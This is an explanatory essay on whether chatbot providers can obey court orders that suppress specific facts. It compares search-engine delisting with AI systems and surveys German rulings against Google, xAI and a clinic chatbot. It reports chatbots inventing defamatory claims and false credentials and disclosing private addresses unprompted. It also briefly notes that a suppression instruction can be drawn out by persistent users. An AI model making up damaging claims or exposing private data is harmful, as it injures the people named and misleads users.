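# Can language models comply with court orders to suppress specific facts?

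## What a suppression order demands, and where a fact sits in a language model service

A suppression order is a binding instruction from a court or regulator that forbids someone to state, show or link to a particular fact or claim. The forbidden item is the target fact, whether true or false. Some orders protect people with old convictions that the law now disregards. Others hide a defendant's name before trial or stop a false accusation from spreading. Suppression orders long concerned mostly newspapers and broadcasters. Since 2014, when the EU's highest court decided the Google Spain case, search engines have had to deal with them too.

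A language model is a program that composes text one word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are chatbots that run on such models, and the company that offers a chatbot to the public is its provider. A newspaper can comply with a suppression order by cutting a sentence, and a search engine can comply by removing a link, but a provider has to prevent its chatbot from stating the fact in text it has not yet generated. The difficulty depends on the wording of the order and on which part of the service supplies the fact.

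### Four kinds of order

Delisting removes a link from the results of searches for a person's name while the page itself stays online. The English High Court first ordered Google to do this in April 2018, as Antoniou reported in *First English "right to be forgotten" trial against Google LLC* (2018). In *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), two businessmen sought the delisting of links about their old convictions. Both convictions were "spent", which means that English law treats the offender as if he had never been convicted once a set period has passed. Mr Justice Warby granted NT2's claim and refused NT1's. NT2 had received six months for conspiracy to carry out surveillance. He had pleaded guilty, shown remorse and moved into a different field, and the judge saw no need to warn anybody about him. NT1 had received four years for conspiracy to account falsely. He was still in business, showed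 no remorse and had misled the court. A spent conviction therefore does not by itself entitle someone to delisting, and somebody has to weigh each case.

The order NT2 won was also narrow. Google had to remove the pages from results for searches on his name, but could still return them for other searches.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, with fines or imprisonment for disobedience, and a court can use one to forbid a false claim. NT2's case also involved a false claim. One link led to a national newspaper item that wrongly suggested he had made money from his crime and tried to shield it from creditors. The judge upheld the complaint, but the remedy was again delisting because NT2 had sued the search engine and not the newspaper, so the case is an imperfect example of a court forbidding a false claim. When a chatbot writes such a claim, its provider can't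 point to a separate author. Courts in Munich and Hamburg have already made orders against AI companies over statements their systems generated.

An order to suppress a false claim requires something the provider already wants, because a chatbot that answers accurately will not repeat the claim. If the claim is true, however, the provider must make an accurate chatbot withhold correct information.

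Anonymity and name-suppression orders leave the events public but hide who took part in them. In December 2018 an Auckland court gave interim name suppression to the man accused of murdering Grace Millane, a British backpacker. The order forbade linking his name to the murder. The murder was public knowledge, and the name alone meant nothing to most readers. The South China Morning Post reported that Google then revealed his identity to subscribers of an email service about trending topics in New Zealand.

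Orders like this can be short-lived. On 5 October 2026 the High Court in London temporarily barred the news producer ITN and the Guardian from publishing serious allegations about a man it called PPT (Wragg, *Case Law*, 2026). A judge dismissed the man's claim on 3 November, but the press still could not name him while an appeal was pending (Ponsford, *Judge rules against 'famous man'*, 2026). The press named him a week later, about five weeks after the first order (Meyjes, *David Walliams allegations explained as celebrity Injunction lifted*, 2026). A provider that had altered its model in October to remove the name would have had to restore the name in November.

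The rarest kind of suppression order is itself secret. In early 2022 someone working for the British government mistakenly released a dataset about more than 33,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK. The government feared that the Taliban would use it to find and kill them. On 1 September 2023 a judge granted a superinjunction, which lasted until 15 July 2025. The High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025) explains that it prohibited disclosure of both the release and the injunction. ICLR's *Comments on the MOD Afghan data leak superinjunction case* describes it as reportedly the first superinjunction granted against the whole world. Even a polite refusal would have been dangerous under this order, because a chatbot that told a user it could not discuss the dataset for legal reasons would have revealed the injunction and much of the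 secret about the release. The provider would have needed the chatbot to answer exactly as it would if it knew about neither.

### Whom an order binds, and what breaches it

Although it was made "against the world", the Afghan superinjunction applied only to people who knew about it, so a provider that had never heard of it could not have disobeyed it. The duty to comply also begins only when a provider learns of the order. The Auckland court made its order on 10 December 2018, but a Google manager told the government that the company did not receive it until 14 December, according to Newshub's *Grace Millane* (2018). The justice minister still called the breach unacceptable. According to the New Zealand Law Society's *Google apologises for name suppression breach*, Google apologised and offered to suspend the part of its system responsible. That would have switched off a feature rather than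 just removing one name from it.

An English suppression order can apply to anyone who knows of it, including a language model provider that is not a party to the case. The High Court's *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (2025), the order that replaced the superinjunction, begins with a penal notice, a formal warning about punishment. It covers anyone who knows of the order and disobeys it, helps another person to breach it, or otherwise "undermines or frustrates" its terms. The court may fine them, seize their assets or send them to prison. The notice in the High Court's *PHJ -v- UJV (injunction with anonymity and reporting restrictions orders)* (2026) instead refers to outsiders who "wilfully" disobey. That wording would be much more favourable to a provider whose chatbot revealed a name despite serious precautions. But a penal notice is only a warning and does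 not set out the whole law of contempt, so a provider would be unwise to rely heavily on that one word.

A provider may know that an order exists and still not know what to block. The court published the order in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *YTN -v- NTY (anonymity order)* (2026) on the judiciary's website, but with initials in place of the claimant's name. In the High Court's *FTP -v- Independent Television News and Guardian News & Media* (2026), the supporting evidence is in a confidential schedule. To block the right name, a provider would have to get it from the parties or the court and keep it on a list, and it is dangerous to hold a list of everyone with an anonymity order.

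Complying with a suppression order can require more than avoiding a particular sentence. The 2025 Afghan order protects the dataset and any information that a person knows, believes or suspects comes from it. It forbids publishing personal data from that material, and it requires people who hold copies to hand them over or destroy them within seven days if the ministry asks, with safeguards for lawyers and for journalists at the media companies in the case. The order still lets people refer to the protected information to get legal advice or in legal proceedings, and nothing in it affects Parliament. A chatbot has little means of telling whether a user is a claimant preparing questions for her solicitor or a curious stranger.

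Lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to make reasonable efforts. Someone with a duty of result fails if the forbidden thing happens at all, while someone with a duty of effort fails only if their precautions were inadequate. NT2's case involved both. The High Court awarded him no compensation for past listings, because Google had shown that it took reasonable care, but the court still made the delisting order. A search engine can meet the stricter duty, since a given link either appears under a given name or does not. A language model provider could take every sensible precaution and still find that one answer in ten thousand discloses the fact. It would then have met a duty of effort but breached a duty of result.

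Time limits differ too. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, under certain conditions, to have personal data erased. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) explains that erasure must happen "without undue delay", which in practice means about a month, with two more months for complex requests. PPT's temporary injunction was issued and ended in roughly that time.

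### The case of Anna Berg

An invented case will help to compare the technical measures. Anna Berg is a pharmacist who was convicted of a crime in 2009, and old newspaper reports of the conviction are still online. One court order forbids a chatbot's provider to link her name to the conviction. A second order forbids the false claim that she took bribes. A novelist with the same name has no connection to the pharmacist or the orders, and wants people to be able to find her books.

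The conviction order resembles the one NT2 won, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a search engine. If a user searches for pharmacists convicted in 2009, a search engine that has delisted the old report from searches for her name may still show it. A chatbot that answers the same question will put her name next to her conviction. Whether that breaches the order depends on whether "link her name" refers only to questions that contain her name or to any answer that does. Judges who wrote orders with search engines in mind had no reason to specify which.

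### One question on its way through a chatbot

Suppose a user asks what the pharmacist Anna Berg is known for. This prompt (the text a user sends) contains nothing forbidden. Another user might paste in a 2009 newspaper report that mentions her conviction and ask for a summary. The summary would link her to the conviction even if the model had learned nothing about her in training. Software that checks incoming text could stop this, although it is debatable whether summarizing a user's own document discloses anything.

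The service puts its own instructions in front of the user's question before sending both to the model. Users do not normally see these instructions, which set the chatbot's manner and limits. A provider can add a line telling the model not to discuss Anna Berg's conviction. Trend, Zhang and Rakotoarivelo (2023) describe an early trial in which researchers got a model to withhold a famous scandal by telling it that the information was subject to a right-to-be-forgotten request. The method takes little work, and an engineer can delete the line on the day the order ends. But the line has to state the fact in order to forbid it, which puts the fact in the conversation, where a persistent user may get it out.

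Many services next fetch web pages or documents that look relevant and add them to the model's input. This step, called retrieval, can bring back the newspaper page that delisting left online. Journalists at the website Futurism gave xAI's chatbot, Grok, the names of 33 people who were not public figures, in prompts as short as a name and the word "address". Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them, according to *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026). Because the addresses were current, they probably came from fetched pages rather than training, though nobody can be sure from the answers alone. A provider can exclude a page from retrieval much as a search engine drops a link.

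The model itself consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what the model outputs. The model uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next word, given the text so far. If the training data included reports of Anna Berg's trial, the word "convicted" may be more likely after her name than after another pharmacist's. The weights contain no entry for her that an engineer could look up and delete.

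Experts seem to disagree about whether language models store personal data. In the article by Trend and colleagues, Rakotoarivelo explains that models cannot store specific personal data or documents. Zhang and colleagues report that models memorise personal data and can reproduce it even when nobody has asked for it. The two works share an author, and their claims are broadly compatible if "store" means keeping a record. A model keeps no such record, but its parameters can still lead it to produce the same words.

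The bribery order is difficult for a different reason. A model can hallucinate, that is, compose a false statement that no source contains, and Zhang and colleagues stress that this does not require any false text in the training data. A claim about bribes might sound plausible when it concerns a pharmacist with a conviction. The model could also attribute the conviction to the novelist, a new falsehood that neither order mentions. Engineers can try to change the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, a technique called unlearning, but there may be no data about the bribes to unlearn.

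In a step called sampling, software then picks the next word at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If "convicted" has a 2 per cent chance at some point in the answer, it will appear there about one time in fifty, and the words after it will usually be consistent with it. A provider can set a word's probability to zero, but the model can state the same fact in other words, and thousands of harmless answers need the word "convicted".

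The answer may still have to pass an output filter, which is software outside the model that checks prompts or answers and blocks or changes them. This is the last chance to stop a fact from any of the earlier stages, including one that the model made up. The filter must recognise both the fact and which Anna Berg the answer is about. If it blocks every answer containing that name, it keeps out the pharmacist's conviction but also withholds lawful answers about the novelist, which is called over-blocking.

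The service usually keeps an answer after the user has read it. When the chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt in the autumn of 2026, its user data went up for sale. State attorneys general estimated that the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). An answer that discloses the target fact despite the provider's precautions is a leak. If the service draws on earlier chats, it can repeat a leak stored in one of them. The leak can also end up in the next model's training data, since providers may train on users' conversations with chatbots. Deleting the stored chat prevents both, but someone has to notice the leak first.

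### Why one clean answer proves little

Anna Berg's lawyer might ask the chatbot once about Berg's past and get a harmless reply. Because of sampling, the next user who types the same words may get a different one. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same prompt about a dead professor of medicinal chemistry in two separate conversations. The answers differed, and both were wrong, with errors about his publications and date of death. The model was GPT-4, now several generations old, but current chatbots still sample their words.

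If a question produces a leak with probability *p* each time someone asks it, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a leak rate of 5 per cent, the lawyer's single test will come out clean 95 times in 100, but twenty users who ask the same question have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one leak among them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 clean answers in a row. A rate of one in a thousand would still produce around ten leaks for every 10,000 people who ask.

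A provider can remove most of this variation by making the software always choose the most likely word, but that helps only with one fixed wording. A question about Anna Berg's "legal troubles" gives the model different text from a question about her "convictions", so every probability that follows is different. The same is true of a question in Finnish, or a request for a short story about her career. Retrieval may also fetch different pages next week. The 3,000 clean answers therefore apply only to the exact question the tester typed, on the days of the test.

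A chatbot can also reveal a fact without being asked about it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, from February 2026, concerns a report that Grok publicly gave a performer's private legal name and date of birth without anyone asking for them. A lawyer who asked only about Anna Berg's criminal record, however many times, would not find out that the chatbot mentions it when a user asks which pharmacy in town to go to and she owns one of them.

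## How search engines carry out delisting and injunctions

Anna Berg's lawyer could check a search engine much more easily than a chatbot. The lawyer would search for Berg's name on Google and know within minutes whether the results still linked to the 2009 newspaper report. Results vary somewhat by country and from day to day, but the report has a fixed web address that the lawyer could look for.

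### From request to removal

Berg would start by entering her name and the web address of each page she wanted removed from the results in Google's online form. Google acts on the addresses people give it, so if another website had copied the report, that copy would stay in the results until she found it and requested its removal too.

Google then has to decide whether Berg is entitled to the removal. According to Google's *Updating our “right to be forgotten” Transparency Report*, it must consider whether the information is "inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive" and whether the public still has an interest in finding it. Berg's conviction is old, which helps her case, but her current work as a pharmacist may count against her, particularly if the crime involved medicines.

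If Google agrees, it delists the newspaper's page, and pages about the novelist Anna Berg still appear. Google can't tell which Anna Berg a user means, but it doesn't need to, because the only link it removes is about the pharmacist. If Google refuses, the pharmacist can go to a data protection regulator or a court, and either can order the removal.

The removal does not apply everywhere. According to Search Engine Land's *Law and reputation firms generate 21% of Right to Be Forgotten delistings*, Google drops the link from its European sites, and from all its sites, including google.com, when the search comes from the requester's own country. If Berg lived in Finland, a user in Helsinki would not find the link on google.com, but a user in Chicago would. In Google v CNIL (2019), the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal.

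The procedure dates from the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2014 judgment in *Google Spain and Google*. In 2010, Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection authority that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper pages from 1998 announcing a property auction to recover his social security debts, a matter that had been resolved years before. The authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, *La Vanguardia*, which had printed the notices on a ministry's orders to attract bidders. It upheld his complaint against Google, which challenged the decision in court.

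The judges gave two reasons why Google could be at fault for linking to a page that the newspaper was entitled to publish. First, a search on someone's name gives any user a "structured overview" of that person, connecting facts that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. Second, pages are easy to copy and many publishers are outside the reach of EU law, so people who had to go to the publisher first would often get little protection. Google therefore had to remove a link even where the page was lawful and the information true, if the information had become irrelevant or excessive with time. The person does not have to show that the link caused harm. The main exception is for people whose role in public life gives the public a strong reason to find the information.

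A chatbot's summary of someone's life is, if anything, more of an overview than a page of links. Zhang and colleagues argue on similar grounds that organisations that train language models are "controllers", the EU's term for those who decide why and how to process personal data and are responsible for it. That argument would extend the duty to chatbots, but not the remedy, because the Court told Google to remove links.

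### Old charges and disputed claims

EU law forbids most processing of data about a person's health, sex life or beliefs, and restricts the processing of data about crimes. A search engine that had to obey those rules in advance would need to inspect every page before listing it. In GC v CNIL (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether search engines had to do this. Google had refused delisting requests from four people in France, and the French regulator had declined to intervene. One was a former local politician who wanted a satirical video about her private life delisted, and another was a former spokesman for the Church of Scientology. Investigators had questioned the third in an inquiry into party funding that began in 1995. The fourth had been sentenced to seven years in prison for sexual assaults on children.

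The Court held that the rules apply to search engines only once someone asks for a delisting. Google then has to determine whether keeping the link is "strictly necessary" for the public's freedom of information. For reports of old criminal proceedings, it must consider, among other things, how serious the offence was, how the case ended, how much time has passed and what part the person plays in public life.

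The proceedings against the man in the party funding inquiry ended in 2010 with an order discharging him, but most of the links led to articles from the start of the investigation, which could not mention the order. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019), even when Google may keep such links, it must rearrange the results so that pages giving the current legal position come first. A provider could imitate this by having its chatbot put the outcome first whenever it mentions an old charge. But the chatbot would have to get the outcome right every time, whereas Google only has to move up an existing page.

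In TU and RE v Google (2022), two managers of an investment group asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's investment model and, they said, contained false information. They also wanted Google to remove small preview pictures of themselves. Google answered that it did not know whether the articles were accurate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022) explains that, under the ruling, the person making the request must prove that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only supply evidence that they could reasonably be expected to find, and they don't have to sue the publisher first. Google does not have to investigate. If the evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious, Google must remove the link. Otherwise it may refuse, and the person can then go to a regulator or court. Once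 Google learns of legal proceedings over the disputed content, it must warn users about them.

Berg could use her bribery order as evidence under this test, since the Court gave particular weight to judicial findings. A provider that received the same order would at least not have to decide whether the claim was false.

The judges said the preview pictures needed a separate assessment. A photograph may help readers understand an article, but when Google shows it in the results without the article, it may do little more than intrude on the person's privacy. A chatbot removes context in much the same way when it takes one sentence about a conviction from a long article.

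### How often people ask

Google received more than 654,000 delisting requests between May 2014 and February 2018, covering 2.43 million web addresses, according to VentureBeat's *Google has received 2.4 million right to be forgotten URL delisting requests* (2018). It removed 43 per cent of the addresses, a rate that had stayed roughly constant. If Google was broadly right to keep the rest, a chatbot provider that granted every such request would withhold a lot of information that EU law allows people to find.

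By the end of May 2019 the total had passed 3.2 million addresses, an increase of about 53,000 a month since February 2018. Zhang and colleagues call these requests, but Google's study, *Five years of the Right to be Forgotten*, counted addresses, and the average request listed between three and four. The study also found that 1,000 requesters had made 16 per cent of all requests. Search Engine Land reported slightly earlier figures, in which the top 1,000 made 14.6 per cent of requests and obtained 20.8 per cent of delistings. Most of these requesters were law firms and reputation management agencies. Their share of delistings may be higher because they choose better cases than ordinary people do, or because they list more addresses in each request.

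About 17 per cent of removals in the five-year study related to the requester's legal history, including crimes. If Google was still removing about 43 per cent of the addresses it was asked to remove, that share would be roughly 240,000 links in five years. Google can handle this many because each link is one more entry on a list. A provider that relied on written instructions to its model would struggle to include even a fraction of that many with every question.

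### Court orders against links and pictures

Many injunctions against search engines resemble delisting, with a judge making the decision. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Paris judge ordered Google France in September 2014 to delete links to statements that a criminal court had already found defamatory. The judge set a penalty of €1,000 for each day of delay and refused to limit the order to google.fr. In a dispute over the rights to broadcast sports matches, Google received three orders covering 115 web addresses. It delisted 78 in France and found that it had already delisted the other 37 there. Google could account for all 115 because the orders concerned specific addresses.

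Such an order does not cover a copy that later appears at a new address. Max Mosley, a former head of the motor-racing federation FIA, spent years on this problem. In 2008 the *News of the World* published pictures from a secretly filmed private sexual party. A London judge awarded him £60,000 and permanently barred the newspaper's publisher from using the pictures again, but the injunction did not bind anyone else. According to the High Court of Justice's *Mosley v Google Inc & Anor* (2015), Google blocked each page that Mosley's lawyers identified, but other pages remained and new ones appeared. Mr Justice Mitting called the effort "a Sisyphean task". Mosley had spent more than €600,000 on removals, according to The Irish Times' *Mosley wins privacy case against Google over S&M images*. He asked courts in several countries to make Google block the pictures themselves, wherever they appeared.

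The Paris court agreed in November 2013 and ordered Google to filter nine pictures out of its results for five years, as Marie-Andrée Weiss explained in the Digital Media Law Project's *French Court*. People remained free to write about the pictures. Google objected that EU law forbids courts to impose general filtering. The judges replied that these nine images were precisely identified and had already been found illegal by courts. They also accepted an expert's evidence that a filter would be simple and cheap to build and would recognise copies as well as originals.

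Google also warned of over-blocking. The court thought the risk minor, because any picture similar enough to trigger the filter would also show sexual intimacy, and no one's right to display it would outweigh Mosley's privacy. Weiss found this reasoning surprising. The same reasoning would not help a provider that filtered Anna Berg's name, since the novelist has every right to be found.

Two months later the Hamburg District Court made a similar order over six pictures. *LG Hamburg Orders Google to Filter Search Results* (Rupp, 2014) reports that Mosley had by then successfully taken court action in 23 countries. *LG Hamburg, judgment of 24.01.2014* (2014) limited the order to Google's German site and set a maximum fine of €250,000 for each breach. Mosley lost the rest of his claim and had to pay 81 per cent of the costs.

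Crossley (2014), in *Case Law, Hamburg District Court*, translated parts of the court's reasoning about the filter. Crossley had acted for Mosley against the newspaper, so he was not a neutral source. The judges held that removing pages on request was not enough, because it left Mosley to do the monitoring. They considered the pictures unlawful in every context, so a filter would not have to analyse the surrounding page. Google argued that existing image-recognition programs could not do the job. Some of these programs compute a "robust hash", a short code designed to stay the same when a picture is resized or slightly altered. The court complained that Google had not described any effort to develop something better, and for lack of evidence it left open whether a filter would be unreasonable or block too much. Its order therefore rests largely on what Google failed to show, and is weak evidence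 that filtering works.

In January 2015 Mr Justice Mitting refused to throw out Mosley's English claim, but the parties settled before any court decided it. In Panopticon's *Mosley v Google*, the barrister Anya Proops noted that all the pictures still appeared to be available through Google on the day she wrote.

Even a perfect image filter would not have removed written claims about the party. The Hamburg judgment records that the party had no connection with National Socialism, contrary to what the press had first suspected. DW's *Google told to ditch Mosley pics* (2014), a news report about that judgment, still called the party Nazi-themed. A language model can learn a false claim from a report about a court case just as it can from the original story.

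### When Google supplies the words

Google has often argued in court that its links lead to content other people wrote. But in Paris, Mosley's lawyers produced a paper commissioned by Google that described search results as the company's own speech, to claim constitutional protection for them in the United States. The judges cited the paper extensively, according to the Digital Media Law Project. They observed that making editorial choices did not fit the neutral and passive role of a host, which European law shields from liability for other people's content. They held Google liable for acting too slowly after Mosley's complaint in 2009, but did not call it an editor.

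Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had gone further in May 2013 in a case about autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a search. In the BGH's *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013), the suggestions for a man identified as R.S. had included his name followed by "Scientology" and by "Betrug", German for "fraud". Google's software had derived these combinations from its users' behaviour, rather than finding them on a web page and linking to it. The court therefore regarded Google as a creator of content and denied it the protection available to intermediaries, according to WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, an entry in Stanford's database of internet liability law.

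The BGH's judges did not object to the software itself. Google had no general duty to check suggestions in advance, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported, but it had to prevent further violations once someone told it about one. They sent the case back to the lower court.

Autocomplete is the closest precedent in search for a language model, because it too can put together a claim without a source. But autocomplete suggestions are only a few words long, so Google can keep a list of word combinations never to show. Such a list would not stop a chatbot from writing that R.S. cheated his investors. A Munich court has since faced a related question about AI Overviews, the summaries written by a language model that appear above Google's search results.

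In February 2018 the BGH ruled against a couple who wanted Google to stop linking to forum posts that insulted them in its search results. The court held that a search engine need not inspect pages before listing them, and becomes liable only after a specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. Someone who objects to a chatbot's answer can give the provider an equally specific notice by attaching the question and the answer. But the provider would find it much harder to prevent the same violation from happening again, as the autocomplete ruling requires.

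### Orders to a company outside the case

Google was the defendant in the German and French cases. American claimants often sue only the person who posted something, win an order, and send it to Google. In Equustek (2017), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order against Google even though Google was not a party to the underlying lawsuit, but such orders are legally doubtful in the United States. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. In Hassell v. Bird (2018), the California Supreme Court relied on it to release the review site Yelp, which had not been sued, from an order to delete a customer's reviews.

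A Texas judge made such an order on 19 May 2026, in a dispute over photographs of a data centre under construction in Memphis. The owner, CTC Property, accused a former technician of misusing confidential information and had obtained an injunction against him in August 2025. The new order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Texas Court Orders Google to Remove Information Posted by User*, covered material he had posted on Google Maps or any other public platform, and gave Google 72 hours from service to remove what CTC identified. The blog, written by law professors, called the order "pretty clearly unconstitutional" as far as it concerned Google, which had never had a chance to argue against it.

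The order also applied to anyone else who had notice of it and could remove the material. It defined confidential information to include anything describing the data centre's design, so a written description could count as well as a photograph. A chatbot provider that received the order could probably say that its model's own description of the building was not material "posted by" the technician. CTC also had to identify the specific content, which it could not do for a sentence the chatbot had not yet written.

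### How hidden facts came out anyway

A delisting can reveal the information it is meant to hide. Minhui Xue and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Right to Be Forgotten in the Media* (2016), using 283 British news pages that Google was known to have delisted. An outsider can often work out who made the request by searching for each person named in the article. If the article comes up for its headline and for everyone else's name, but not for "Anna Berg", then Anna Berg probably asked for the delisting. The researchers showed that a third party who did not already know which pages were delisted could discover new cases, along with the requesters' names, by running such searches on articles about crime and similar subjects. Someone could try the same method on a chatbot that refuses to discuss one person's past but talks freely about everyone else's.

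In December 2018, a Google email in New Zealand sent subscribers the suppressed name in the Grace Millane case. Delisting would not have prevented this, because it takes effect only when a user searches for a name, and these subscribers had not searched for anyone. A company that runs several services has to apply an order in each of them, including any that send out information unprompted.

### What made delisting workable

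Delisting survived these failures because Google could identify what it had removed and restore it. A delisted page stays in Google's index for other searches, so if a court reverses a decision or the requester runs for parliament, Google only has to lift the restriction on one name. The table compares the features that made this possible with what a language model service offers.

| Feature of delisting | What it allowed a search engine to do | Nearest equivalent in a language model service |
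|---|---|---|
| A web address as the unit | Remove exactly the item in the request or order | Retrieval can exclude an address, but the weights have no separate entry for the fact, and an answer can state it in many different words |
| A name as the trigger | Hide the link only in searches that contain the name | A filter can look for the name, but the fact may come up in answer to a question that does not contain it |
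| A reversible central change | Apply one change to every user of the affected sites, and undo it later | A provider can add or delete an instruction or filter rule just as quickly, but altered weights need a second alteration or a return to an older version |
| A record of the decision | Count the addresses removed and refused, and let a regulator or court review each one | A provider can record the order and its own response, but cannot list the answers that the response will affect |

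## What courts have ordered AI companies to stop saying

When a language model composes a false claim, a court has to describe the claim and forbid the company to repeat it, because it can't order anyone to remove a link. The Munich Regional Court I issued such an order against Google on 28 May 2026. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), lists the banned claims individually and addresses most of the arguments a provider is likely to raise.

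### The order against Google

The claimants were a Munich publishing house and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the publisher's name and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. Six days later a new search produced a similar answer in different words. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another company and did not mention the publishers.

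The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address, and pointed to an online form. The lawyer resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February a search still returned much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

The court forbade Google to claim that the publishing house:

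- commits scams or dubious business practices, is known for them, or shows signs of them
- has connections with certain other companies, whose names the published judgment leaves out
- lures customers into "subscription traps", so that they take out paid subscriptions without knowing it
- relies on phone calls that never took place, or sends unexpected bills after such calls for services such as "business listings"
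- keeps demanding money from customers who have already paid
- often changes its name and web addresses to make it harder to identify
- does not unlock digital content that customers have paid for
- cannot be reached by phone and ignores written enquiries

Seven of the eight bans, with small changes, also protect the subsidiary. For each breach the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or detain its managers for up to six months.

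In urgent proceedings, a German court can rely on sworn statements, so the publishers did not have to prove all this at a full trial. An affidavit stated that they had nothing to do with the companies in the overview. The affidavit came from the German publishers' and booksellers' association, according to *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land. Google offered no substantial reply to it.

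Google had to show that any factual claims that could seriously harm the publishers' reputation were true. It cited angry customer reviews, but the judges would not treat unverified reviews by strangers as evidence, and none of the reviews described a customer subscribing unknowingly. A newspaper accused of a false report can call the reporter to testify or produce her notes, but an AI provider has only the pages its system fetched, which will not support a claim the model made up.

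The court allowed Google to repeat one claim from the overviews, that the publishers were linked to a debt collection company. It did not consider this claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

### Whether the words belong to the company

Google mainly argued that it only displayed information from other people's websites. It relied on the 2018 ruling on search engines by Germany's Federal Court of Justice and said the publishers' complaint had not revealed an obvious violation.

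The Munich judges replied that an AI Overview is a text written by Google's system, not a list of results. The system had written this one under its own headings and ended it with advice on what victims should do. Most importantly, the text contained claims that none of the linked pages made. If Google was not responsible for those claims, nobody was, because the publishers could hardly sue a law firm whose page was linked for a sentence the firm had never written.

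The judges also thought that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to AI Overviews. Search engines are protected because nobody could use the internet without them and because they cannot investigate every page they list. The judges reasoned that people can manage without AI Overviews and that Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it. Because the publishers had complained, the court did not decide whether Google had to make that comparison only after a complaint. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

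Such a comparison would have caught the claims about the publishers, but it would also have caught much else. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) mentions that the startup Oumi analysed overviews that used Gemini 3, an earlier Google model. Oumi found 91 per cent of the answers correct, but the linked pages did not support 56 per cent of the correct ones. If Google had blocked every unsupported answer, it would have withheld more than half of the correct ones.

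At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know they should not trust AI text blindly and can follow the links. The court compared users to people who read only the headlines on a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everybody had to check all the links.

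Courts in Hamburg and Hamm had reached similar conclusions. The Hamburg case concerned Campact, a German campaigning association. On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a user on the social network X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state money, and wrote that a high share of Campact's funding came from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on the point. In its order of 23 September (LG Hamburg, 2025), the court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. It rejected the idea that readers discount what an AI writes, because Grok described its statements as based on facts.

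The Hamm case, from May 2026, concerned a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, has published the judgment. A user asked whether the two doctors who run the company, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were and offered an appointment. When the user asked more questions, it gave the doctors two more specialist titles, neither of which exists. Aesthetify said the chatbot's material came only from the company's own web pages and FAQs, and nobody disputed that those were correct about the two doctors.

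Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided its answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already held a company responsible for contracts that its software put together without human help, and the Hamm judges saw no important difference. They allowed a further appeal.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled the other way in LG Berlin II (2026), rejecting a perfume company's complaint about AI answers that named its brands alongside cheap imitations. EU trademark law applies only to a business that uses a brand in its own commercial communication and controls that use. The judges found that the search engine operator did not steer what the AI texts said and had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. They also noted that the system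 writes a new answer each time, so no answer can be reliably repeated.

The Berlin court said that a trademark injunction can only be directed at someone who can end the use and obey the ban. If judges applied that condition to false claims about people, providers with less control over their models would be safer in court. The Hamm court took nearly the opposite view and treated Aesthetify's success in correcting its chatbot as proof of control. The rulings do not strictly conflict, because the German law on personal and business reputation applies to anyone who causes the harm, whether or not they were at fault. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the patent and trademark firm Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could lead providers to suppress too much.

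Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal the Munich judgment. It told Reuters that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) predicts that the company will rely on the Berlin ruling. There seems to have been no public news of the appeal since.

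### Orders against text that has already gone

The overviews had changed by the time the Munich court decided. A search for the publisher and "Betrugsmasche" now brought up a text with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google said that a revision through machine learning had removed the old text, and that there was therefore no danger of repetition and no urgent need for a ban.

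An injunction governs future conduct, so a court grants one only if there is a risk that the defendant will repeat the violation. German courts presume this risk after a first violation. Stopping the conduct does not remove the risk, so the defendant normally has to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition.

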